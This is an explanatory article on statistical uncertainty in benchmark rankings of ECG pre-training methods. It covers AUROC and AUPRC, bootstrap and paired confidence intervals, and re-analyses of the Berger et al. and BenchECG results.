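# Whether leaderboard rankings of pre-training methods survive confidence intervals

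## How a pre-training method gets its score, and where chance enters

Pre-training means training a machine-learning model on a large general dataset before using it on a specific task. It helps when raw data are plentiful and labels are scarce. For example, a hospital may hold hundreds of thousands of heart recordings, of which cardiologists have labelled only a few thousand for any one disease. Researchers also pre-train models on brain signals, medical images and text.

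A paper that proposes a new pre-training method usually supports it with a table of benchmark scores in which the highest number is in bold. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a "highest number is best" mentality in language-model research, where authors highlight the top result without necessarily testing whether its lead is statistically significant. On one heart-signal benchmark that Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026) re-examined in *Position: Evaluation of ECG Representations Must Be Fixed*, first and second place differ by 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether a lead like that means anything depends on how much chance could have changed the two scores.

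### From a heart recording to a classifier

Berger and colleagues pre-train on 800,035 ten-second electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from 161,352 patients. Each recording has a text report. A pre-training method uses such data to produce an encoder, a network that turns a recording into a list of numbers called its representation. The methods differ in their training task. Some mask part of the signal and train the network to fill it in. Others train it to give related recordings similar representations, or to match each recording with its report.

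The researchers then freeze the encoder, so that its weights no longer change, and move to a smaller dataset with labels. One standard choice, PTB-XL, has 21,837 recordings from 18,885 patients, divided into training, validation and test portions. Every recording goes through the frozen encoder. For each label, the researchers fit a linear probe, a simple linear classifier that sees only the representation. Berger and colleagues use logistic regression:

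p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)))

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the numbers in the representation, and p is the estimated probability that the label applies. Fitting finds the weights w and the constant b that best match the training labels, with a penalty on large weights. The researchers try a range of settings, keep the probe that does best on the validation portion, and only then run it on the test portion.

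A linear probe is deliberately weak. It can do little with a poor representation, so a high score is mostly due to the encoder. Researchers can check how much of the score comes from pre-training by probing an encoder with random weights in the same way.

### AUROC, AUPRC and the macro-average

The probe gives each test recording a score between 0 and 1. To sum up how well those scores separate positive cases from negative ones, most papers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positives that a classifier catches against the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for raising an alarm moves from strict to lenient. The area has a simpler meaning too. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case. Hanley and McNeil showed in 1982, as *Bayes'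 theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* recounts, that the area is equivalent to a much older rank statistic, Wilcoxon's. In practice one can therefore compute it by counting pairs:

AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (positives × negatives)

If a model scores two positive test cases at 0.9 and 0.3, and three negative ones at 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, there are 2 × 3 = 6 positive-negative pairs. The positive at 0.9 outranks all three negatives, while the positive at 0.3 outranks only the negative at 0.1. Four of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.67. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

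Many papers also report the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many false alarms accompany the positives a model finds. A common way to estimate it is to go down the list from the highest score, note at each positive what share of the cases so far are positive, and average those shares. In the example, the positives rank first (1 of 1) and fourth (2 of 4), so the estimate is the average of 1 and 0.5, which is 0.75.

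Now suppose a second encoder puts a negative first, then both positives, then the other two negatives. Each positive outranks two negatives, so the AUROC is again 4/6. The AUPRC drops to 0.58, the average of 1/2 and 2/3. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, explain the difference with a pair of formulas:

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − P(negative) × E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

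In both formulas, t is the score of a randomly chosen positive case, E is the average over such cases, and FPR(t) is the share of negatives that score above t. The AUPRC divides that share by the proportion of all cases that score above t. Because this proportion is small near the top of the list, ranking a negative above a positive lowers the AUPRC more there than further down, whereas it lowers the AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the list.

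The choice of metric matters in practice when a condition is rare. If 10 patients in 10,010 have a disease, a false positive rate of only 1% still means 100 false alarms, so even a model that detects all 10 patients is right in only 10 of its 110 alarms. Its AUROC can still be excellent, which is why Berger and colleagues want the AUPRC reported beside it. McDermott and colleagues dispute a stronger claim, common in the literature, that the AUPRC is the better metric whenever positives are rare. They argue that the choice depends on which mistakes matter in use, and that someone comparing models with no particular use in mind has no reason to value correcting one mistake over another. They also prove that the AUPRC can favour improvements in groups where the condition is more common. Rankings of pre-training methods usually compare models with no particular use in mind, so the objection counts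 against replacing the AUROC with the AUPRC, but not against reporting both.

A benchmark with many labels yields many AUROCs. The usual headline is their unweighted mean, the macro-AUROC. With K labels:

Macro-AUROC = (AUROC₁ + AUROC₂ + … + AUROCₖ) / K

Of the 28 ECG papers that Berger and colleagues surveyed, 25 used a main metric that weights every label equally. A label with three positive test cases therefore affects the score as much as a label with several hundred.

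### Two kinds of noise

If the positive patient who scored 0.3 in the five-case example is replaced by another who scores 0.6, the AUROC rises from 4/6 to 5/6, even though the encoder and probe are unchanged. This is test-sampling noise, the variation in a score that comes from which cases happen to be in the test set. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example with language models. Model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and model B answers 52. Over repeated draws of 100 questions, A's count would have a standard deviation of 5, so a gap of two is unremarkable. This is true even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question.

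Training noise arises because training starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so a different seed gives a somewhat different encoder and hence a different score on the same test set.

Training with five seeds and reporting the spread of scores on a fixed test set measures training noise but, as Wang points out, misses test-sampling noise completely. If a team instead trains once and resamples the test set, it measures test-sampling noise but not training noise.

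Which kind is larger depends on the setting. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each, on five tasks with images, text and protein fragments. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and random initial weights generally caused less than half as much. The total was about as large as the improvements being published in those fields.

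The 1,000-item test in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) implies a sampling error of about ±3.4 percentage points, and the variation between training runs of its fine-tuned language model was roughly twice as large. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) sensibly measures the variation between seeds and compares it with test-set intervals for the same benchmarks.

The two kinds are also hard to separate. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) starts from a finding that seeds can differ by 1.3% in accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard image benchmark. Seeds that scored well on one set of test data did no better than average on a second set. Much of a training run's apparent advantage may therefore come from happening to suit those particular test cases, and a paper that reports its best seed has probably not found a better model.

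André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, distinguish the performance of one trained model from that of the whole learning procedure, including its seeds and training data. A hospital about to install a particular encoder needs to know how that one model performs. But an outperformance claim, a paper's statement that its pre-training method is better than earlier ones, is about the procedure, so an interval from a single trained encoder leaves out part of the uncertainty.

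### What a confidence interval is

A confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. Here, the true value is the score the encoder and probe would get on unlimited cases from the same population. For large test sets, a common 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is the standard deviation of the score across many test sets of the same size. The interval's width typically shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

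The 95% is how often the procedure produces an interval that contains the true value. Once the researchers have computed a particular interval, say 0.88 to 0.92, the true value is either inside it or outside. The usual misreading is that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, which *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* attributes to confusing what one knows before seeing the data with what one knows afterwards. The 95% also isn't the chance that a second study's estimate will fall inside the first study's interval. According to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, that chance is 83% for a study of the same size, even under ideal conditions.

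These misreadings are very common among trained people. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how researchers, students and professionals read statistical results. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about an interval, and only about 2% rejected all six. Experience made no meaningful difference. Other researchers have criticised that questionnaire, but later studies with different questions also found high error rates.

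### The bootstrap

The AUROC is not a simple average over cases, so its standard error has no formula as convenient as the one for accuracy. The bootstrap avoids the need for one by treating the test set as if it were the population. The most common version, the percentile bootstrap, works as follows.

1. From the n test cases, draw n cases at random with replacement. Some cases will appear twice or more, and others will be missing.
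2. Recompute the score on this resample. For the macro-AUROC, that means every label's AUROC and then their mean.
3. Repeat many times. Berger and colleagues use 1,000 resamples, André and colleagues mostly 9,999.
4. Sort the results and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains spans the 95% interval.

Computing the interval requires no retraining and usually takes seconds. The encoder and the probe stay fixed, so the interval reflects only test-sampling noise.

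To test such intervals, André and colleagues fitted smooth distributions to the results of real medical-imaging models, drew thousands of artificial test sets from them, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. The percentile bootstrap was the most robust type across settings, but with 10 cases, its nominal 95% intervals for accuracy contained the true value only about 91% of the time. That rate reached 94% with about 50 cases for accuracy, while balanced accuracy, its macro-averaged counterpart, needed three times as many. The severe failures in classification came mostly from test sets with very unequal classes.

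The five-case example illustrates why, since about 9% of its resamples would contain only positives or only negatives, leaving the AUROC undefined. André and colleagues did not study benchmarks where one recording can have several labels, as ECG recordings do, but an interval around a macro-AUROC with rare labels may well be too narrow.

Resampling also has to account for groups of related cases. If one patient contributed four recordings, the recordings are not independent, so the bootstrap should draw patients instead of recordings. Ignoring the grouping can make the standard error much too small. On a reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once the calculation allowed for the grouping.

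### Comparing two methods on the same cases

An interval around each score describes each method separately. An outperformance claim concerns the difference between them, and the difference has an uncertainty of its own. If A and B are the two scores, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Var is the variance, the square of the standard error. Cov, the covariance, measures how much the two scores rise and fall together from one test set to another. They usually do so when both methods are tested on the same cases, because a test set with many hard cases lowers both scores. Wang compares this to school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may simply have been easier. If both took the same exam, the ten-point gap is stronger evidence of a real difference between them. Comparing two methods on the same cases in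 this way is called a paired comparison.

Take an invented example in which method A scores 0.90 and method B scores 0.88, each with a standard error of 0.01. Their separate 95% intervals run from 0.88 to 0.92 and from 0.86 to 0.90, so they overlap across half their width. Miller gives the formula in terms of the correlation, which is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × correlation × SE(A) × SE(B))

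| Correlation between the scores | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for A − B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | −0.008 to 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.0004 to 0.040 |
| 0.8 | 0.006 | 0.008 to 0.032 |

With correlation 0, as when the methods are scored on different test sets, the interval for the difference includes zero and the comparison is inconclusive. With correlation 0.8, the interval lies well above zero, so test-sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain A's lead. The lower end of the interval reaches zero at a correlation of about 0.48. All three rows have the same two scores and error bars, so a reader needs both methods' predictions on each test case to tell which row applies.

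For AUROC and macro-AUROC, the paired bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the difference between two methods' scores without a formula. It repeatedly resamples the cases, scores both methods on the same resample, and records the difference. The middle 95% of those differences form the interval.

The gain can be substantial in real data. Wang compared two training runs of a language model on 500 programming problems. An unpaired bootstrap showed no meaningful difference. With pairing, the difference was 1.7 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each run's results over five consecutive checkpoints, which removes some randomness in the model's answers, raised this ratio to 3.5.

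Overlapping intervals therefore do not settle a comparison, even when the two estimates are independent. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* gives an example in which the intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, yet the difference between the independent estimates is significant at P = 0.03. If two intervals of the form estimate ± 1.96 standard errors do not overlap, however, the difference is significant whatever the correlation between the estimates, because the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors.

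A non-significant difference does not prove that two methods are equal. In the first row of the table, the data are equally compatible with no lead and with a lead of 0.04, twice the one observed. Readers often miss this. Lytsy and colleagues describe work in which 39% of Australian students took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval. To show that two pre-training methods perform equally well, researchers would have to specify in advance what difference is too small to matter, then collect enough test cases for the whole interval to fit inside that margin.

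## Five ECG pre-training methods compared again with confidence intervals

In a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Berger and colleagues at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital compared five published ECG pre-training methods on the same data, with a 95% confidence interval around every score. Three methods usually score well above the other two, but the order of those three depends on the benchmark, the label and the number of labelled recordings. On one benchmark, a statistically significant lead comes almost entirely from labels with fewer than ten positive test cases.

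### What 28 papers reported

The researchers also surveyed how the field reports its results. They searched machine-learning venues since 2019 and found 56 papers, kept 11 after screening, and added 17 that those papers cited. Ten of the 28 gave no results for individual labels, 12 gave no uncertainty for their main results, and 17 did not compare their method with a random encoder. Only the two papers that introduced the methods ASTCL and sEHR-ECG gave per-label results, uncertainty and a comparison with a random encoder.

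Seven of the eight papers from 2021 and 2022 quantified uncertainty in some form, compared with nine of the 20 from 2023 to 2025. The sample is small and leans towards machine-learning venues, so the decline may be partly chance, but there is no sign of improvement. Of the five methods that Berger and colleagues then tested, only KED had per-label results in its original paper. The papers on MERL and HeartLang reported no measure of uncertainty.

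### The methods and the tests

Two of the five methods learn from the signal alone. CLOCS cuts each ten-second recording in half and trains the encoder to represent halves of the same recording similarly and halves of different recordings differently. HeartLang treats heartbeats as words and a recording as a sentence, and trains the network to fill in missing words.

The other three also use text. MERL trains the encoder to match each recording with its written report. D-BETA adds a second task, reconstructing the recording and the report. KED matches recordings with text and adds medical knowledge about the diagnoses to that text.

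All five encoders were pre-trained on the same dataset, MIMIC-IV. For MERL and D-BETA, Berger and colleagues used the encoders that the methods' developers had published. They retrained CLOCS so that a difference in pre-training data would not skew the comparison. The public code for the best version of CLOCS handled only one lead, meaning one of the 12 views of the heart that a standard ECG records, so they extended it to 12. The CLOCS scores therefore come from their adaptation, and the method's developers might have achieved higher ones.

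The sixth competitor is a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, with random weights and no training.

There are six evaluation settings. Three are the field's standard benchmarks, whose labels come from reading the ECG itself:

- PTB-XL has four label sets: Super (5 broad diagnostic classes), Sub (23 narrower diagnoses), Form (19 waveform features) and Rhythm (12 heart rhythms).
- CPSC2018 has 9 labels for rhythms and waveforms.
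- CSN has 48 usable labels of the same kind.

The remaining settings use information from outside the ECG. EchoNext has 12 labels taken from ultrasound for structural heart disease, such as a leaking valve. The hemodynamic task is to infer from the ECG whether two catheter-measured pressures are raised, one in the lung arteries and one that reflects the filling of the left heart. The forecasting task is to predict whether a patient will develop heart failure within a year.

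The researchers fitted a separate logistic-regression probe for each label, choosing among 16 combinations of settings. On PTB-XL, CPSC2018, CSN and EchoNext, they repeated this with 1%, 10% and 100% of the training labels. They computed confidence intervals with a paired bootstrap.

Berger and colleagues tested differences between methods with permutation tests, which estimate how often a gap as large as the observed one would arise if the two methods were interchangeable. In a paired version, the researcher swaps the two methods' predictions on a random selection of test cases, recomputes the gap, and repeats this many times. If few of the shuffled gaps are as large as the real one, the difference is significant. Because many comparisons will produce some large gaps by luck, they also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons.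 For example, six encoders form 15 pairs, so correcting for all of them would lower the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.0033.

### The macro-AUROC table

The macro-AUROCs below are for training with all the labels. For PTB-XL Super, CPSC2018 and EchoNext, each value is the mean of the published per-label scores, so the last digit may be off by one.

| Benchmark | Random | CLOCS | HeartLang | KED | MERL | D-BETA |
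|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL Super | 0.861 | 0.821 | 0.824 | 0.909 | 0.901 | 0.893 |
| PTB-XL Sub | 0.834 | 0.803 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.905 | 0.899 |
| PTB-XL Form | 0.756 | 0.715 | 0.707 | 0.851 | 0.853 | 0.845 |
| PTB-XL Rhythm | 0.787 | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.959 | 0.903 | 0.968 |
| CPSC2018 | 0.850 | 0.802 | 0.849 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.958 |
| EchoNext | 0.773 | 0.714 | 0.736 | 0.766 | 0.791 | 0.774 |

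A conventional paper would put the highest number in each row in bold, which would give KED two wins, MERL two and D-BETA two.

Several of these leads are too small to show which method is better. KED leads MERL by 0.015 on PTB-XL Sub, but the difference is not significant, with intervals of 0.909 to 0.929 for KED and 0.890 to 0.918 for MERL. On PTB-XL Form, the order of the top three methods is noise. MERL leads KED by 0.002 there, and MERL's own interval is more than ten times as wide as that.

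The gap between the text-trained methods and the rest is much better supported. On PTB-XL Sub, the lowest lower bound among KED, MERL and D-BETA is 0.882, and the highest upper bound among the other three encoders is 0.859. On Form, these bounds are 0.821 and 0.780. The two groups' intervals don't overlap, so these differences are significant.

The labels may partly explain this. Written ECG reports describe the same rhythms and waveforms that the standard benchmarks test, so a method that learns from reports has already trained on terms close to the labels. On EchoNext, where the labels come from ultrasound, the advantage mostly disappears, and KED, which ranks first on PTB-XL Sub, scores slightly below the untrained network. But five methods are too few to separate the effect of text from the other differences between the methods.

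### Leads on single labels

The per-label scores contain much clearer differences than the averages do. Here are some of the largest, with the number of positive test cases:

| Label | Dataset | Positives | Random | MERL | KED | D-BETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial premature beats | PTB-XL | 40 | 0.614 | 0.720 | 0.934 | 0.985 |
| Atrial premature beats | CPSC2018 | 134 | 0.706 | 0.779 | 0.861 | 0.927 |
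| Atrial premature beats | CSN | 130 | 0.708 | 0.799 | 0.941 | 0.987 |
| Left ventricular hypertrophy | PTB-XL | 214 | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.949 | 0.862 |
| Low voltage in all leads | CSN | 145 | 0.908 | 0.922 | 0.936 | 0.862 |

The confidence intervals of KED and D-BETA do not overlap in any row. These rows were picked as the most striking from about a hundred labels, which exaggerates the differences. But D-BETA leads on atrial premature beats (extra heartbeats that come too early) in three separate datasets, so luck with the test cases is unlikely to explain that lead.

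D-BETA does poorly where the height of the signal matters. Left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, typically makes some ECG waves taller. On PTB-XL, D-BETA detects it significantly less well than the random encoder. On CSN, which has only 22 positive test cases of hypertrophy, D-BETA beats the random encoder but again trails KED. D-BETA's encoder may discard some information about amplitude while keeping information about timing.

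If so, much of the macro-AUROC ranking depends on which labels a benchmark includes. D-BETA comes first on PTB-XL Rhythm, where the labels are all about rhythm. It comes third of the three text-trained methods on PTB-XL Super, where hypertrophy has a fifth of the total weight. Adding two more voltage labels to a benchmark would move D-BETA down, even with the same encoders.

### A significant lead that rests on 38 positives

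On CSN with all training labels, D-BETA scores 0.947 and KED 0.910. The difference of 0.037 is large for this field and significant in Berger and colleagues' test. It looks like the clearest win for any one method on the standard benchmarks.

However, 14 of the 48 labels have fewer than ten positive test cases each, and only 38 in total. Those 14 labels contribute 0.037 to D-BETA's average lead over KED across all 48 labels. On the other 34, the two methods perform about the same on average. D-BETA does better on some, such as premature beats, and KED does better on others, such as low voltage.

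Ventricular bigeminy, a rhythm in which every second beat is an extra one from the lower chambers, makes the largest contribution to D-BETA's lead over KED in macro-AUROC. The training, validation and test sets each have only one positive recording. D-BETA scores the test recording above nearly all the negatives, for an AUROC of 0.992, while KED's AUROC is 0.244. This one recording adds 0.016 to D-BETA's lead, over 40% of the total.

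The published intervals for bigeminy are narrow, from 0.233 to 0.254 for KED and from 0.989 to 0.994 for D-BETA, but they don't account for which patient with bigeminy happened to be in the test set. Another patient's recording could have scored very differently. With only one positive, the AUROC is the share of negatives that this recording outranks. About 37% of bootstrap resamples leave the recording out, which makes the AUROC undefined. The rest contain it one or more times, so their AUROCs vary only with which of the thousands of negatives were drawn.

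A permutation test doesn't remove the problem, because it also uses only the recordings at hand. Its result may hold for these test cases, but it is weak evidence that D-BETA would beat KED on 48 labels in a new sample of patients. Berger and colleagues recommend excluding labels with too few test examples. If they applied their cut-off of ten positives to CSN, D-BETA's lead over KED would nearly disappear.

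### Different tasks and different amounts of labelled data

MERL never comes clearly first on the standard benchmarks, but it does best on structural disease. A February 2026 preprint of the study covered only CLOCS, MERL, D-BETA and the random encoder. In it, MERL scored 0.795 on EchoNext, with an interval from 0.785 to 0.805. The upper bounds for D-BETA and the random encoder were 0.775 and 0.783, both below MERL's interval. These intervals are more trustworthy than those for CSN because the EchoNext test set has one recording per patient and at least 20 positives for every label. In the later per-label results, MERL's lead over D-BETA shrinks from 0.030 to 0.017.

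MERL is also slightly ahead in the preprint's heart-failure forecasting results, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.82 for D-BETA, 0.78 for the random encoder and 0.75 for CLOCS. On the two pressure tasks, MERL has the highest scores, 0.75 and 0.76, but its intervals overlap with the random encoder's. That test set has only 1,015 recordings, too few to reliably detect differences of a few hundredths.

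The amount of labelled data can also reverse an order. These are the preprint's results for PTB-XL Super:

| Share of training labels | Random | CLOCS | MERL | D-BETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.596 | 0.756 | 0.809 | 0.856 |
| 10% | 0.831 | 0.809 | 0.879 | 0.885 |
| 100% | 0.861 | 0.821 | 0.903 | 0.893 |

With 1% of the labels, D-BETA's lead over MERL is much larger than the noise. The lead is even larger on CPSC2018, where D-BETA scores 0.874 and MERL scores 0.720. With all the labels, MERL is ahead on PTB-XL Super.

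The best argument for pre-training is also in this table: with 1% of the training labels, about 170 recordings, D-BETA nearly matches the random encoder trained on all 17,000 or so. A hospital with 170 labelled recordings would gain a great deal from pre-training, which the headline comparison at 100% doesn't show. The benefit doesn't extend to every task. On EchoNext with 1% of the labels, D-BETA scores 0.690 and the random encoder 0.685, a difference well within sampling noise.

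### Left bundle branch block

Complete left bundle branch block delays the signal to the heart's left side, which visibly widens the waveform. Every encoder detects it well, at least by AUROC. PTB-XL's test set has 54 positive cases.

| Metric | Random | CLOCS | HeartLang | KED | MERL | D-BETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.973 | 0.984 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| AUPRC | 0.880 | 0.676 | 0.867 | 0.949 | 0.947 | 0.970 |

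The AUROCs are all within 0.026 of each other, while the AUPRCs span almost 0.3. The test set has about 2,100 recordings without the block, so an average of 34 of them outrank each true case at an AUROC of 0.984, compared with about two at 0.999. That gap of 0.015 in AUROC makes a very large difference to a cardiologist who works down the list from the top.

The random encoder has a lower AUROC than CLOCS but a much higher AUPRC. Most likely it ranks nearly all the positives at the top of the list and a few very far down. Those few lower its AUROC a lot but its AUPRC only a little. The better choice depends on whether a missed case or a false alarm is worse.

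The AUPRC doesn't separate the leaders, KED, MERL and D-BETA. Their intervals overlap heavily and, with 54 positives, are up to 0.1 wide. CLOCS is clearly behind all three, since its interval ends at 0.794 and the lowest of theirs starts at 0.889.

### The random encoder

The untrained network beats CLOCS in five of the six rows of the macro-AUROC table. It clearly beats HeartLang on PTB-XL Super, PTB-XL Form and EchoNext, and roughly ties with it on PTB-XL Sub and CPSC2018. In their conference slides, Berger and colleagues call the untrained network's performance surprisingly good and conclude that no pre-training method is clearly best.

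Their tentative explanation is that many findings are so visible in an ECG that random convolutions do not destroy them. A random convolutional network slides thousands of arbitrary filters along the signal and records how strongly each responds. If a disease makes a wave wider or taller, some of those responses change, and a linear probe can learn which ones if it has enough labelled examples. The PTB-XL Super table fits this account, since the random encoder is nearly useless with 170 labelled recordings but respectable with 1,700.

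CLOCS fails to beat a random ResNet-18, which needs no pre-training, but this doesn't show that pre-training made the CLOCS encoder worse. CLOCS uses a different network, and it sees each recording as two five-second halves whose predictions the researchers average. To measure what pre-training adds, one would compare each encoder with an untrained copy of itself. *MS-ECG-FM* (2026), which introduces a newer ECG model, uses this kind of baseline, with random weights in the model's own architecture.

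A random encoder is also one draw of random weights, and another draw would score differently. Berger and colleagues built 36 variants of their random encoder. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studied brain signals, found that two draws of the same random encoder differ by 0.030 on average. If ECG encoders vary as much, the random encoder's lead of 0.031 over CLOCS on PTB-XL Sub could disappear with another draw, though its lead of 0.059 on EchoNext is less likely to disappear.

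### How far the tests can be trusted

Berger and colleagues tested one trained encoder per method, so their intervals and significance tests leave out training noise. This omission matters most for close comparisons such as KED against MERL. Training noise is unlikely to eliminate the 0.15 gap between D-BETA and MERL on CPSC2018 with 1% of the labels.

Scores also moved for other reasons when the study was corrected. The researchers found that their download command could skip files without warning, which had left different incomplete copies of PTB-XL, CPSC2018 and CSN on different servers. They completed the data, reran the experiments with new seeds, and reproduced the results on two machines. MERL's score on PTB-XL Form rose from 0.835 in the preprint to 0.853, even though its developers had supplied the encoder already trained. That change is nine times MERL's lead over KED on the same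 benchmark. The random encoder's score there rose from 0.678 to 0.756, so its gap to MERL shrank from 0.157 to 0.097. The researchers report that none of their conclusions changed, which is plausible because their main conclusion is that close rankings are unreliable.

A non-significant gap does not show that two methods are tied. If the KED and MERL scores on PTB-XL Sub were independent, their published intervals would imply a 95% interval for KED's lead of roughly −0.002 to 0.032. Pairing would probably narrow that interval, and the Bonferroni correction widens it. Either way, the data are compatible with a negligible lead and with a lead of 0.03, which would be a respectable result for a new method.

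For some datasets the intervals are probably too narrow because patients have several recordings. The forecasting data contain 426,081 recordings from 46,694 patients, about nine each, and MERL's interval there is so narrow that both ends round to 0.83. Berger and colleagues describe resampling the test set and don't mention drawing whole patients. If they drew individual recordings, the lead of 0.01 over D-BETA is less certain than it looks. CSN's files don't identify patients, so the same person's recordings may be in both the training and the test portion.

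The researchers call their statistical test one choice among several, and later ECG papers have chosen differently. *CardioLoom* (2026) uses a paired bootstrap that resamples whole patients wherever they can be identified. It replaces Bonferroni with the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant. With 89 label-level comparisons per metric, Bonferroni would require a p-value below 0.0006. A bootstrap with 1,000 resamples can hardly produce a value below 0.001, so no difference, however large, could have counted as significant.

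*MS-ECG-FM* also resamples patients, but before resampling it excludes from most averages any label with fewer than ten positives or fewer than ten negatives in the full test set. For each resample, the researchers subtract one model's score from the other's on each label and average the differences. If a label's AUROC is undefined in a resample, they drop that label for both models. This is clearly better for a benchmark like CSN, because the 14 rare labels would never enter the average.

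### Objections to the study's proposals

Berger and colleagues also argue that the field should test encoders on a wider range of medical tasks, and they answer two objections to this.

One objection is that nobody can predict some of these outcomes well from an ECG. Whether a patient develops heart failure next year depends on much that the recording doesn't contain, so even a perfect encoder would score far below 1, and the task might seem a poor benchmark. The researchers reply that noisy or ambiguous labels have kept scores far from perfect on many influential benchmarks, yet better methods have still scored higher on them, and that the part of the outcome that can be predicted from the ECG can be medically useful. This seems right, but they don't discuss one drawback. If all good methods score close to the same low maximum, separating them takes more test cases, which is already a problem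 for the pressure tasks.

The other objection is that the most valuable data belong to hospitals that cannot release them. The pressure and forecasting data in this study are private, so outsiders cannot check those results. Berger and colleagues point to competitions with hidden test sets, in which participants submit a model and the host runs it. They want hosts to publish how they chose the patients and defined the labels, and to allow audits where possible. Hidden test sets could also help with the statistics, because a host that stores every model's predictions can run paired comparisons between any two, while a reader of published papers usually has only the scores.

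As of early December 2026, the developers of the five methods do not appear to have published a reply. They could reasonably argue that a linear probe trained on all the labels understates the value of methods built for scarce labels. The developers of CLOCS could also argue that someone else adapted their method to 12 leads. Neither objection would contradict the finding that many of the gaps between methods are within the noise.

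## ECG benchmarks whose error bars measure different things

Berger and colleagues resampled the test cases and kept every encoder and probe fixed. Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues (2025), in *BenchECG and xECG*, did the reverse: they kept the test cases fixed and trained each probe five times with different seeds. Their benchmark, BenchECG, has ten tasks on public datasets and compares published ECG encoders with xECG, an encoder of their own. These are the linear-probe results for the five broad diagnostic classes of PTB-XL:

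| Encoder | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder | 0.917 | 0.000 |
| xECG | 0.915 | 0.000 |
| xECG's method with a different network | 0.914 | 0.000 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.902 | 0.000 |
| ST-MEM | 0.867 | 0.001 |

A standard deviation reported as 0.000 is below 0.0005. Resampling PTB-XL's test cases gives much wider error bars. KED's 95% interval on the dataset's 23 narrower diagnoses extends 0.010 either side, which implies a standard error of about 0.005, at least ten times as large as that standard deviation. Both kinds of error bar can be correct because they measure different sources of random variation.

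### Why a new seed barely changes a linear probe

Training a probe means minimising a loss, a number that grows as the predicted probabilities move away from the true labels. For logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, the loss is

L(w, b) = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ|w|²

Here y is 1 for a positive recording and 0 for a negative one, p is the probe's probability, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum runs over the training recordings. Because the encoder is frozen, each recording's representation z stays the same throughout training. The curvature of L along any direction u of unit length in the space of weights is therefore

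Σ p(1 − p)(u·z)² + 2λ

No term in the sum can be negative, and 2λ is positive, so the loss is convex and has a single lowest point. Every run moves toward that point regardless of the seed, but small differences remain because training stops before reaching it exactly.

Fine-tuning, which also changes the encoder's weights, has no such guarantee. Its standard deviations on PTB-XL are still at most 0.001, probably because all five runs start from the same pre-trained weights.

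Metrics that depend on a decision threshold vary more than AUROC. On DeepBeat, a set of pulse recordings from wearable devices, ST-MEM's probe has a standard deviation of 0.006 in AUROC but 0.048 in accuracy. A slight shift in the constant b can change accuracy by moving many cases across the threshold, but it doesn't affect AUROC because the cases stay in the same order.

### What five runs can show

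Lunelli and colleagues compare encoders with Welch's t-test, which divides the gap between two means by its standard error:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s is the standard deviation across runs and n is the number of runs. For ECGFounder and xECG on PTB-XL, s is below 0.0005 and n is 5, so the denominator is below 0.00032. A gap of 0.002 then gives a t above 6, while the threshold for significance is at most 2.8. With 500 runs, a gap of 0.0002 would also be significant.

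That result is evidence only that ECGFounder's published encoder scores higher than xECG's on these test recordings, whichever seed is used to train the probe. The ranking could differ for other patients. If test sampling gives each score a standard error of 0.005, the two scores would need a correlation of about 0.98 across test sets for a paired comparison to detect a gap of 0.002.

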